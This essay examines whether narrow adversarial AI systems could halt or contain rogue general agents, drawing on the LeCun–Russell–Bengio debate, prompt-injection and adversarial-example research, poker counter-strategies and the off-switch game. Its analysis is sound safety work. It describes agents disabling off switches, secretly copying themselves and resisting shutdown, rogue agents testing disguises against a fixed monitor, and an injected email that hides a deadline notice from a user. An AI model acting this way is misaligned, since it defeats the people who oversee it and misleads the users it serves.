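# Can Narrow Adversarial Systems Disable or Contain More General AI Agents?

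## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

In February 2016 Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, suggested countering a dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can apply its abilities to almost any task, with a "narrow" AI. This would be a specialist "whose only expertise and purpose is to destroy the nasty AGI". Given the same computing resources, LeCun wrote, the specialist would be better at attacking than the AGI would be at defending itself. He posted this on Facebook between mock computer tags reading "not_being_really_serious". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, reprinted the post, assumed that the tags covered the narrow-AI idea, and answered only LeCun's other remarks on AI risk.

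In a Quora question-and-answer session, LeCun said that if a general AI and a narrow adversarial AI have equal computing resources, "the second one will win", much as a tiger, a shark or a virus can kill a more intelligent human. City AM's *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* reported his remarks.

In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. A long Facebook exchange followed between them and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, includes LeCun's five reasons not to worry. The fifth states the proposal most bluntly, saying that a machine designed solely to neutralise an evil superintelligent one "will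 win every time, if given similar amounts of computing resources". In another comment, reproduced in Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, he wrote slightly more cautiously that such a machine "will almost certainly succeed". Russell disagreed with LeCun's general position, and Bengio asked how much certainty would be enough.

By 2024 the proposal no longer relied on a specialist system. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun expected many developers to build safe and capable systems, which could then act against any that went rogue: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". A rogue AI is a system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Using capable AI systems to police other capable AI systems is a different proposal from the one of 2016 and 2019, so evidence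 for one does not necessarily support the other.

### What the claim assumes

LeCun never described a design for the specialist, but his claim depends on several premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

- The target has a weakness. Some input or situation makes it fail, even though it is more capable than the attacker overall.
- A cheap specialist can find that weakness. LeCun grants the attacker equal computing resources, but defenders may not have them, particularly if the rogue system has already taken over a large share of the available machines.
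- The weakness outlasts attempts to fix it, whether by the target itself or by whoever maintains it.
- The attack reaches every running copy of the target.
- The attack makes the target halt, and does not simply make it misbehave in some new way.
- The attacker does not become a danger itself, for example by damaging legitimate systems or by slipping out of its owners' control.

Most research on attacking AI systems examines whether weaknesses exist and how much effort it takes to find them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024. A strong result in this research lends LeCun some support, but it doesn't show that anyone could deliver the attack to a system that is trying to avoid it.

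### Narrow systems, general agents and the attacks on them

A narrow adversarial system is a program built or trained only to make a particular target fail, stop or stay confined. LeCun's example of narrow ability was a $30 toy that beats its owner at chess. The word "narrow" can cause confusion because it may describe either a system's abilities or its assignment. A large language model that a security team points at a single target has a narrow assignment but broad abilities, so it resembles the AI police of 2024 more than the specialist of 2016.

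NIST defines an agent as software that interacts with its environment, receives information and takes self-directed actions towards a larger goal that someone else has set. Many current agents run on a language model in a loop. The model produces text, surrounding software turns that text into an action such as opening a web page or running a command, and the result goes back into the model as input. A general agent is one that pursues goals over many steps and can do many kinds of task, including defending itself. The agents that researchers attack today are much weaker than the world-conquering machine in LeCun's post, so experiments on them are indirect evidence about it.

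Three kinds of attack come up repeatedly in the evidence.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) changed the pixels of ordinary pictures, with a strict limit on how much any one pixel could change, so the pictures looked much the same to a person. When asked to describe an altered picture, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to describe a different scene that the researchers had chosen in advance. The highest success rate was 97%.

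A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks matter to LeCun's claim because they show a weakness can survive deliberate efforts to remove it. However, a jailbroken model does more than its developers wanted, so jailbreaking is not a way to stop a model.

A prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. It works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw that NIST compares to the one behind decades of attacks on databases. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. One message looks like marketing but contains text telling the assistant to mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of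 the summary. The user never sees the notice. A defender could in principle use the same channel to tell a hostile agent to stop.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the target. In a white-box attack, they have full knowledge of the system, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. They can then calculate which small change to an input would do the most damage. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and read the answers. NIST uses "gray-box" for the range between the two, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. Researchers who attack game-playing programs use "gray-box" more narrowly, to mean that the attacker can run the target on any input but cannot see the weights. NIST would class that as black-box access. The narrower meaning is useful for LeCun's proposal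 because a specialist that trains against a fixed target needs a great deal of practice and may not need to see inside it.

An attack can be prepared without access to the target model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did all their calculations on freely available models whose weights they could inspect, then showed the finished pictures to commercial models. When they sent the commercial model no queries during preparation, they still reached success rates of up to 93%. However, their result concerns descriptions of single images, and an agent that misdescribes one picture may still carry on with its task.

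### Halting, degrading and containing

Halting an agent means making it stop its task altogether. Lee, Kim and Park (2025) study halting in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, and compare it to emergency-stop buttons in factories and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. They distinguish an internal kill switch, which changes the agent itself and needs privileged access to it, from an external one, which acts only through what the agent encounters. In their experiments, they place text on a web page that a misbehaving agent will visit. They count the agent as halted when it issues a stop action, or when it keeps refusing through repeated retries and takes no further step towards its goal.

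Degrading an agent means making it work worse or waste effort while it keeps running. Lee and colleagues give the example of WebCloak, a defence that scrambles a web page's underlying structure. AI programs can still run on the page, but they struggle to harvest its contents.

Containing an agent means keeping it running but unable to act or spread beyond a boundary. The boundary is usually a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own initiative. Yann LeCun called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and said such incidents are "totally preventable" (reported in Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He may be right that better engineering would have contained the agents, but the incident shows that a leading developer can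 get containment wrong.

An attack can also work as designed and achieve none of the three. NIST separates an availability breakdown, in which a system's outputs or functions become unavailable, from an integrity violation, in which the system keeps working but produces what the attacker wants. Halting an agent is an availability breakdown, but many published attacks cause integrity violations. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes altered images that cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 recognised unsafe content from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 65.7% to 1.0%. Both models kept answering, but they approved images they would otherwise have flagged. Such an attack could make a rogue agent more dangerous.

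### What "reliably" must mean

Security researchers and safety engineers use success rates for different purposes. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its flaws, needs only one successful attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 1%, a red team with a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A shutdown mechanism with the same success rate has only a 1% chance of working on its first real use, when it must work. A failed attempt may also warn the target.

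Dziemian and colleagues' competition shows how much the two standards can differ. Its 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least once, so by a red team's standard the attackers beat them all. But only about 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is a share of attempts or a share of test cases that somebody eventually broke. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier competition, gives rates of nearly 100%, and these need the same clarification.

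The low rates probably understate what a prepared defender could do. Participants were often guessing, and in most scenarios they also had to hide the attack from the user, whereas a shutdown signal need not be hidden. A defender could rehearse against a copy of the target and save the best attack for the real event. But participants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their attacks, which a defender facing an unknown agent could seldom do. A competition of this kind does not measure the figure that matters, which is how often the best rehearsed attack works the first time under real conditions.

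An external halt signal works only if it reaches the agent and the agent then stops. Lee and colleagues call the first condition delivery and the second compliance. Delivery fails if the agent never visits the page containing the signal, or if its software cuts the relevant text before the model sees it.

Stopping every copy of an agent is harder than stopping one. Suppose a signal stops any one copy 99% of the time and the copies fail independently. The chance of stopping all of a hundred copies is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. Identical copies may not fail independently, since an attack that works on one could well work on the rest, but this also means that if one copy resists, others are likely to resist too.

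Reliability also includes selectivity, which means stopping harmful agents while leaving legitimate ones alone. Lee and colleagues point out that a signal halting every agent that reads it would score perfectly on stopping power but would also shut down ordinary web automation.

How reliable a specialist must be depends on how much harm its failure would cause. In the 2019 exchange, Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of fixing misaligned objectives, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk to human existence. The same disagreement applies to a specialist meant to step in when those fixes fail.

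### Three settings

The prospects of a narrow attacker depend heavily on where the agent is running.

The easiest case is an agent running on its owner's machines. The owner can cut the power, revoke the agent's passwords or change the model itself, so they have little need for a narrow system that can outmaneuver the agent. They do need to notice the problem in time and have a boundary that contains the agent until then.

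A company has less control when someone else's agent visits its website or network. It cannot turn the agent off and usually cannot tell which model the agent runs on. It controls only what the agent encounters there, such as the text on a page, the files on a server or the layout of the network. OpenAI's agents moved from the first setting to this one when they reached Hugging Face.

An agent whose copies have spread across machines that no single defender controls is the hardest case. It is also the closest to LeCun's original post, in which the AGI is taking over the world. A defender would have to find the copies, get an attack to each of them and stop them all before they could make more. The original developer would have the advantage of still holding the escaped model's weights, and could use them to rehearse attacks with white-box access for as long as the copies remained unchanged.

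## The case that a specialised attacker wins

LeCun gave two reasons to expect the specialist to win. In the 2016 post that Muehlhauser reprinted, he argued that the narrow AI puts all its power into destroying the AGI, while the AGI must use part of its own for "taking over the world, or whatever it is". In 2019 he added that "specialized machines always beat general ones", which would give the narrow AI an advantage even if both sides put equal effort into the fight.

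### Divided resources

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the two reasons combine. Suppose the attacker and the target have equal computing resources. The attacker spends everything on the attack, while the target spends a share *s* on defence and the rest on its own aims. If each unit of defence is *k* times as effective as a unit of attack, the target loses when *k* × *s* is below 1.

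A target that spends 30% of its resources on defence has *s* = 0.3. If *k* = 2, the target defends twice as efficiently as the attacker attacks, but it still loses because *k* × *s* = 0.6. If *k* = 4, then *k* × *s* = 1.2 and it survives. The break-even point is *k* = 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Focus therefore gives the specialist an advantage that a target with other tasks can overcome only by being much better at defence.

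LeCun's second reason amounts to a claim that *k* is low. It could even be below 1, because an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to protect everything. At *k* = 0.5, the target would lose even if it gave up all its other aims. But some defences take far less effort than the attacks they prevent. Encrypting a message takes a fraction of a second, while guessing a modern encryption key would take longer than the age of the universe. A target that relied on such defences would have a very high *k*.

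The share *s* is just as uncertain. LeCun and Zador argued in 2019 that AI systems have no survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection. If they are right, a typical system might devote almost nothing to protecting itself. However, LeCun's 2016 post is about an AGI "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable", and its designer would presumably give it strong defences.

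The target could also raise *s* once it came under attack. The specialist would still degrade the target, though not halt it, because a target with *k* = 2 has to spend at least half its resources on defence to survive.

In the model, the side with the larger effective effort always wins, and LeCun's "every time" depends on this. Economists who study conflict often assume instead that each side's chance of winning depends on the ratio of their efforts. If the attacker's chance is 1/(1 + *k* × *s*), it wins 62.5% of the time when *k* = 2 and about 45% of the time when *k* = 4. Under this assumption, focus still raises the attacker's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

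### Why specialists might be more efficient

LeCun's fullest defence of specialists is *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote. The paper argues that AI researchers should stop aiming for general intelligence and instead aim for systems that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do.

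The main argument for the specialised attacker is that resources are finite. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks has less for each, and the amount per task approaches zero as the number of tasks approaches infinity. A second argument is based on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. In practice, training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, an effect machine-learning researchers call negative transfer. It happens because the tasks compete for the model's capacity or pull its weights in different directions.

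The paper's main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developers designed and trained it for that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would be worse at proteins than a dedicated system. LeCun made a similar point in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He said that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized" and that researchers hope to build more generic ones.

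These arguments make it plausible that a specialist would get more out of each unit of computing, but they don't establish that it would win a fight. Goldfeder and colleagues do not discuss conflict between AI systems. Unlike the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold predicts, a general agent might change its behaviour to defeat the specialist attacking it. The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't show that the specialist would win either, because it concerns performance across all possible problems, not which of two particular systems is better at a particular task. Only tests can show whether specialists beat general models at a task such as hacking.

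Two of the paper's points also favour the target. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system could match a specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one, so a general agent could include a specialist in defence. They also measure intelligence by how quickly a system learns new skills, and a target that learned quickly would be harder to beat with an attack prepared in advance.

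### Best responses to a fixed opponent

Game theory provides a more exact argument for the specialist that does not depend on how the two sides divide their computing resources. It applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The value of such a game for each player is the average result when both play as well as possible. The players are then in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

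Suppose one player's strategy is fixed and the other player knows it. The other player can choose a best response, the strategy that earns the most against that opponent. A best response earns at least the value of the game, because the player could have chosen an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees that much against anyone. The best response earns more if the fixed strategy contains a mistake that an opponent can exploit.

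Exploitability is the size of that extra gain. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it as the best opponent's payoff minus the value of the game for that opponent. In symbols, if σ is the fixed strategy, *u*(τ, σ) is what an opponent earns on average by playing τ against it, and *v* is the value of the game for that opponent, then

exploitability(σ) = max over all τ of *u*(τ, σ) − *v*.

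In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, earning an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always playing rock would earn 0, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25. Paper is the best response, so the first player's exploitability is 0.25.

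The player who always chooses paper is much more exploitable, losing a full point every round to anyone who always plays scissors. But the rock-heavy player beats the scissors player by 0.25 a round. Game theorists call this non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. It supports LeCun's idea that a system can beat an opponent that is stronger overall.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) shows the same effect in two-player Texas Hold'em, a game with about 10^18 states. The researchers recorded how each of seven programs played, built a model of its habits, and computed a best response to the model in a simplified version of the game. They then played each specialist against its target in the full game. They also tested an all-round program that approximated equilibrium play instead of targeting a particular opponent. The table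 gives average winnings per hand in thousandths of a small bet, the basic unit of betting; a player who always folds loses 750.

| Target program | Won by the specialist built for it | Won by the all-round program |
|---|---:|---:|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | 17 |

Every specialist beat its target by a larger margin than the all-round program did. The targets included PsOpti4 and PsOpti6, which together made up the winner of a 2006 computer poker competition. The largest wins came against A60 and A80, two failed experiments with obvious flaws, while another target, S2298, had much less to exploit.

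The specialists did badly against other opponents. All seven lost to the all-round program, which none of them had trained against. Even A60, the weakest program, beat every specialist except the one built to beat it. This matters little if a defender has only one target and knows exactly what it is, but a specialist used against the wrong target could do more harm than good.

Johanson and colleagues found a partial remedy. They computed strategies that assumed the opponent would follow the model only some of the time and could play freely the rest of the time. These strategies won slightly less against the model but were far less exploitable. A specialist therefore need not be as brittle as the player who always chooses paper.

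In larger games, researchers cannot calculate an exact best response, but they can train a program to approximate one. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) does this by fixing one player's strategy, which leaves the other with an ordinary learning problem that it can approach by trial and error. Researchers have since used this kind of training to make weak Go programs that beat superhuman ones.

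Timbers and colleagues also point out that exploitability does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess player who loses to one particularly clever line is as exploitable as a player who always resigns. A high score therefore does not show that a specialist with few resources could find the weakness.

The theory also does not guarantee that a specialist will win every time. A best response earns at least the value of the game, but the game may favour the defender. If the best-defended target would win nine contests in ten, a specialist that exploited a flaw and won three in ten would do much better than the guaranteed one in ten but would still usually lose.

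### Viruses and protector machines

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun returned to his comparison with a virus. He added that physics limits even a superintelligent machine, and that its size and needs make it vulnerable to physical attack.

The analogy shows that intelligence does not automatically protect the body or machine it depends on. A superintelligent system would still need electricity, chips and cooling. But a virus that can kill a person does not kill everyone it infects, and viruses have had a very long time to adapt to their hosts, who cannot redesign their own cells. People have also used their general intelligence to fight viruses, most successfully by eradicating smallpox with vaccines. So the analogy supports the claim that a simple attacker *can* win, which is much weaker than LeCun's claim that it will.

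Zador's version of the proposal was a reply to Russell's example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a human might switch the robot off, and it has a button that disables the human, its best plan is to press the button. Zador suggested that people might build "protector robots" whose sole goal is to stop other robots from killing humans. They would be at least as well armed as the coffee robots, so attacking people would become riskier.

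This argument is about deterrence, and it requires a less capable specialist than LeCun's does. A protector that won only half its fights might still deter a robot that would lose everything if beaten. However, deterrence works only if the robot knows about the protector, estimates the risk correctly and has a safer way to achieve its goal.

Russell called Zador's solution "frankly terrifying". Bengio took him to mean that the protectors would carry weapons and could have badly specified goals of their own. LeCun replied that they would resemble police more than soldiers, and that their "jurisdiction" would cover only AI systems, never humans. That restriction would help if it held, but someone would have to build it into the protectors correctly, and the two sides already disagreed about whether people can reliably give machines the right goals.

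LeCun also suggested that if people can build AI systems powerful enough to foil human attempts to set their goals, they can build equally powerful ones to set those goals. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, produces fakes and another, the discriminator, tries to spot them. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a fixed discriminator does not work because the generator settles on a single kind of output. A protector whose behaviour never changes could have the same problem, because the rogue system can look for a best response to it.

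LeCun acknowledged in the same exchange that nobody yet had even the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine of this kind, and compared the debate to arguing about "the sex of angels".

In a 2024 interview with TIME, LeCun compared protective AI systems to police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if anyone could download powerful AI. He answered that many Americans have access to powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly. More broadly, he hoped that well-intentioned developers would stay ahead of everyone else. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because societies survive many crimes that the police fail to prevent, but they might not survive one successful takeover by an AI.

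### Practice, a fixed target and comparable resources

The game-theoretic argument holds only if the attacker has had a great deal of practice. Johanson and colleagues typically used 5 million observed hands to model each poker program, although 1 million could give reasonable results. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) later tested smaller samples. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, strategies designed to exploit the opponent more aggressively won less from it and were easier to exploit themselves.

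The choice of training games also mattered. A million games of the target playing against itself were "of no use" for building the counter-strategies, because the target never reached many of the situations an attacker might want to force it into. The researchers got useful data by having the target play a simple program that never folded, which pushed it into unusual positions. They could also see both players' cards after every game. A defender who only watched a rogue agent from outside would have neither advantage, unlike a developer who still held its weights.

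Even unlimited practice may not be enough if the attacker never wins. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against versions of a chess program from different stages of its training. The attacker learned to beat an early version but failed against versions trained for at least twice as long. The researchers believe it could not find a first win to learn from. The chess program was far from perfect, so a target can have weaknesses that this kind of training does not find.

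The target also has to stay the same or nearly the same. Two of the poker programs, S1239 and S1399, used the same method and differed only in how long the method had run. The specialist built for S1399 still beat S1239, but it won about 30% less than the specialist built for S1239. Both specialists lost to S2298, another program from the same family. An attack may therefore still work after a small update to its target but fail after a larger one.

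In 2019 LeCun said in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that developers trained essentially all AI systems in advance, and that these systems then carried out their tasks and could not spontaneously depart from their original behaviour. Such systems are good targets for a specialised attacker. A system that could plan new strategies for itself, which LeCun thought nobody yet knew how to build, would be a much worse target.

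The resource argument applies even if the target is not fixed, but only if the two sides have comparable resources. If the attacker has *r* times the target's resources, the target loses when *k* × *s* is below *r*. With *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 2, the attacker needs more than 60% of the target's computing resources to win. With *k* = 4, it needs more than 120%. A large developer could easily meet either requirement against an agent running on a few stolen machines. But if the target already controlled ten times the attacker's resources, *r* would be 0.1, and with *k* = 2 the target could hold out by spending 5% of its resources on defence.

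## The case that a general agent defends itself, and the view in between

LeCun and Zador expected AI systems to have no survival instinct, and a target that does not try to protect itself is easy to beat. Russell answered that a system can have a reason to protect itself without such an instinct, because it cannot achieve its goal if someone switches it off. If he is right, a specialist will usually face a target that resists.

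### The coffee robot as a decision problem

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described his coffee-fetching robot as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to maximize its total reward. He gave no numbers, but a small example shows how the argument works.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a 10% chance that a human switches it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.9. If it disables the switch beforehand, it is certain to deliver the coffee, but doing so reduces its reward by *c*, leaving 1 − *c*. Disabling the switch is therefore better whenever *c* is below 0.1.

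In Russell's version, the agent loses nothing by pressing the button that disables the human, so any chance of shutdown, "however small", makes pressing it the best plan. The calculation doesn't depend on fear, hatred or a desire for power.

LeCun replied that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee. This is true of a robot with one short task, since it then has no reward left to protect. But suppose a robot has to bring coffee on 1,000 mornings, with a 10% chance each morning that someone switches it off for good before it delivers. It can expect to deliver about 9 coffees if it leaves the switch alone and 1,000 if it disables the switch on the first day, so it would give up as many as 991 coffees to disable it. An AGI trying to take over the world is more like the robot with 1,000 deliveries.

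### Zador's reply about retaliation

In the example, retaliation by humans or by Zador's protector robots raises *c*. If disabling the switch brings a 20% chance that someone destroys the robot before it delivers the coffee, the expected reward for disabling falls to 0.8. That is less than 0.9, so the robot should leave the switch alone.

Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem, like someone who denies that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Russell had claimed only that a harmful action can be the best plan for a robot with a harmless goal. Zador's reply shows that people can change the robot's best plan by changing *c*, but it does not refute Russell's claim.

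Zador also argued that an omnipotent robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is also an outcome he wants to avoid. A robot will choose the method of avoiding shutdown that sets back its goals least. Retaliation must therefore deter it from using any of these methods, including those people may not notice, such as secretly copying itself to another computer.

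Deterrence also works less well on a robot that already expects to be shut down. If the chance of shutdown is 95%, a robot that leaves the switch alone has a 5% chance of surviving. Disabling the switch raises that to 10%, even if there is a 90% chance of fatal retaliation. Zador's protectors would act only against robots that threaten people, which gives robots more reason not to do so. But a specialist already on its way to destroy an agent makes shutdown more likely whatever the agent does, which gives the agent more reason to resist.

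### A robot that is unsure of its goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) examines when a robot would choose to leave its off switch working. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

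Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −1. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always recognises a bad action and stops it, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.7 on average, so the robot should wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse when the human always decides correctly, and that it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

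Human error weakens this result. If the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.7 − *e*, so the robot should wait only if *e* is below 30%. A robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to wait for a human who might make a mistake.

This offers a way to design systems that accept shutdown, but LeCun's specialist is meant for a system whose designers did not do this or did it badly. Even a well-designed robot accepts shutdown only because it learns something about what the human wants from the human's decision to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a lightning strike, from which the robot would learn nothing. It might learn similarly little from a specialist that attacked automatically.

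They also suggest that switching off an advanced AI "may be no easier than, say, beating AlphaGo at Go". Weak programs have since beaten superhuman Go programs, so the comparison is less discouraging than it was in 2016. Some language models have also resisted shutdown in experiments, but having a reason to resist does not mean an agent can succeed.

### How a general agent could fight back

In the earlier model of divided resources, a target under attack could raise *s*, the share of its effort spent on defence. If it dropped all its other work, *s* would be 1, and with equal computing resources it would survive as long as it defended at least as efficiently as the specialist attacked. LeCun's argument about divided effort would no longer apply, and his case would depend entirely on specialists being more efficient.

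The agent would need to notice the attack and have time to respond, so a fast or well-hidden attack might still succeed. A cautious agent could avoid this problem by building its defences before it did anything alarming.

A general agent could also strike first. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio answered the argument that "good AIs" would defeat "bad AIs" because more good people than bad people would own AIs. He wrote that the outcome depends on whether attack or defence is easier, and that a rogue AI could choose an attack that is hard to defend against. His main example is a biological weapon, which the AI could develop in secret and release all at once. If attacking is easier than defending, LeCun's specialist benefits, but so does a rogue AI that attacks people before anyone sends the specialist.

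A general agent could also use specialists of its own. A person who wants to win at chess can run a chess program, and an agent that can write and run software can do the same with security tools. LeCun thought people could build AI systems as powerful as any that escaped their control. By the same reasoning, an agent with enough skill and computing power could build whatever specialist its opponents can. If so, we can't predict which side will win just from the fact that specialists are generally better.

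However, the specialist would start with an advantage. A developer could spend months training it against a copy of the agent, while the agent might first encounter the specialist when it attacked. The agent could practise against attackers it had built itself, but they might not resemble the real one. Its defensive tools would also use up some of its limited computing power.

That supply might not stay limited. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and control more resources. In his 2023 post *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio was most concerned about an algorithmic improvement that would suddenly make one system much more intelligent than all the others. LeCun's condition of equal computing resources would not rule this out, because the more intelligent system could make better use of the same computers.

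### A fixed attacker against a changing target

The poker programs showed that a specialist can lose its advantage when the target changes. The specialist's own weaknesses remain unless someone keeps retraining it.

Bengio's objection that discriminators are biased helps explain why a fixed specialist would be at a disadvantage. He gave the example of actor-critic learning, in which one part of a system chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how good they are. Researchers use the critic's estimates only as a baseline that makes learning less noisy, because if the estimates were the goal, the system would learn to exploit their errors.

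A generator trained against a fixed discriminator has a similar opportunity. Once it finds an output the discriminator accepts, nothing pushes it to produce anything else unless its training also rewards variety.

A rogue agent could treat a fixed specialist in the same way. Suppose the specialist fails to recognise 1% of possible disguises. If the agent has a copy of the specialist and tests 500 disguises chosen independently at random, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that works. A specialist that catches 99% of random disguises could therefore fail almost every time against an agent that can practise.

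Developers could respond by continually retraining the specialist, as they do with the discriminator when they train these networks. The outcome would then depend on which side adapts faster, so LeCun's prediction that the specialist "will win every time" would no longer follow. If the agent adapted by retraining its own weights, it might damage its abilities or change the goals it was trying to protect. Changing its tools or tactics would be safer but might leave the original weakness in place.

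### The specialist as a danger

Zador's armed protectors could also have the wrong goals. Bengio understood this to be Russell's objection to them. LeCun answered that developers can correct a bad objective, citing Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks and time spent in its app. Russell took the same example as proof that competent people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Both were right about Facebook, but an armed protector might do irreversible harm before anyone corrected it. Bengio warned that more powerful systems leave people less time to notice and fix such mistakes.

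Bengio agrees that AI could help defend against rogue AI, but says people would probably need safe and aligned AI first. The proposal is therefore partly circular, because the defence would depend on solving the problem that makes it necessary.

The circularity matters less for a truly narrow system. Bengio calls specialised systems "much safer by nature", because they lack a broad understanding of the world and people are unlikely to lose control of them. This favours LeCun's original proposal over his later AI police. But if defeating a general agent requires planning, deception and an ability to adapt, developers will have to add these abilities to the specialised system, which will make it more useful but less safe.

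People might also refuse to let the defender act. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop dangerous ones, partly because of limited resources and a lack of human trust in the defenders. The law could also restrict the defender. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defensive AI must obey the law while its opponent need not. A specialist pursuing a rogue agent across other people's computers might have to break into them, as the agent would already have done.

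These arguments show several ways a general agent could win, but not that it usually would. Most assume the agent understands the threat, has time to prepare and controls enough computing power to act on its plans. An agent that lacked any of these could still lose to a fairly simple attack.

### The view in between

The intermediate view is that narrow attackers work only when defenders know what the target is and can reach it, and when the target has few copies and is not much more capable than the systems attacking it. Otherwise defenders need other methods, so narrow attackers are only one layer of protection among several. Vermeer (2025) takes a similar view in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND. Bengio likewise says that no proposed tool is a "silver bullet" and calls for "defense in depth".

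The conditions are easiest to meet while an agent is still on its developer's machines, but then the developer hardly needs a specialist. A specialist would be most useful after the agent had escaped but before it had spread widely or changed much. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and defenders who had not built and tested the specialist in advance might miss it.

### The arithmetic of layers

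If two layers of protection each miss 10% of rogue agents, and their failures are independent, the chance that both miss a given rogue agent is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A third such layer would reduce it to 0.1%.

The layers' failures may not be independent. If the first layer misses 10% of agents and the second misses half of those, 5% get past both. If the second misses all of those, 10% still do.

An unusually capable agent might get past every layer for the same reason. Suppose that 90% of rogue agents are ordinary, and each layer misses 2% of them. The other 10% are exceptionally capable, and each layer misses 82% of those. Each layer still misses 10% overall. But even if the layers fail independently within each group, two layers together miss about 6.8% of all agents, and a third reduces this only to 5.5%. Almost all the agents that get through are exceptionally capable, and they are the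 ones defenders most need to stop.

Layers therefore work best when they fail for different reasons. A text signal and a decoy file both depend on what the agent reads, so an agent that ignores unfamiliar text might defeat both. Cutting the power depends instead on finding the right building. Layers can also interfere with each other. Disconnecting a network might stop an agent from spreading but also keep the specialist from reaching it.

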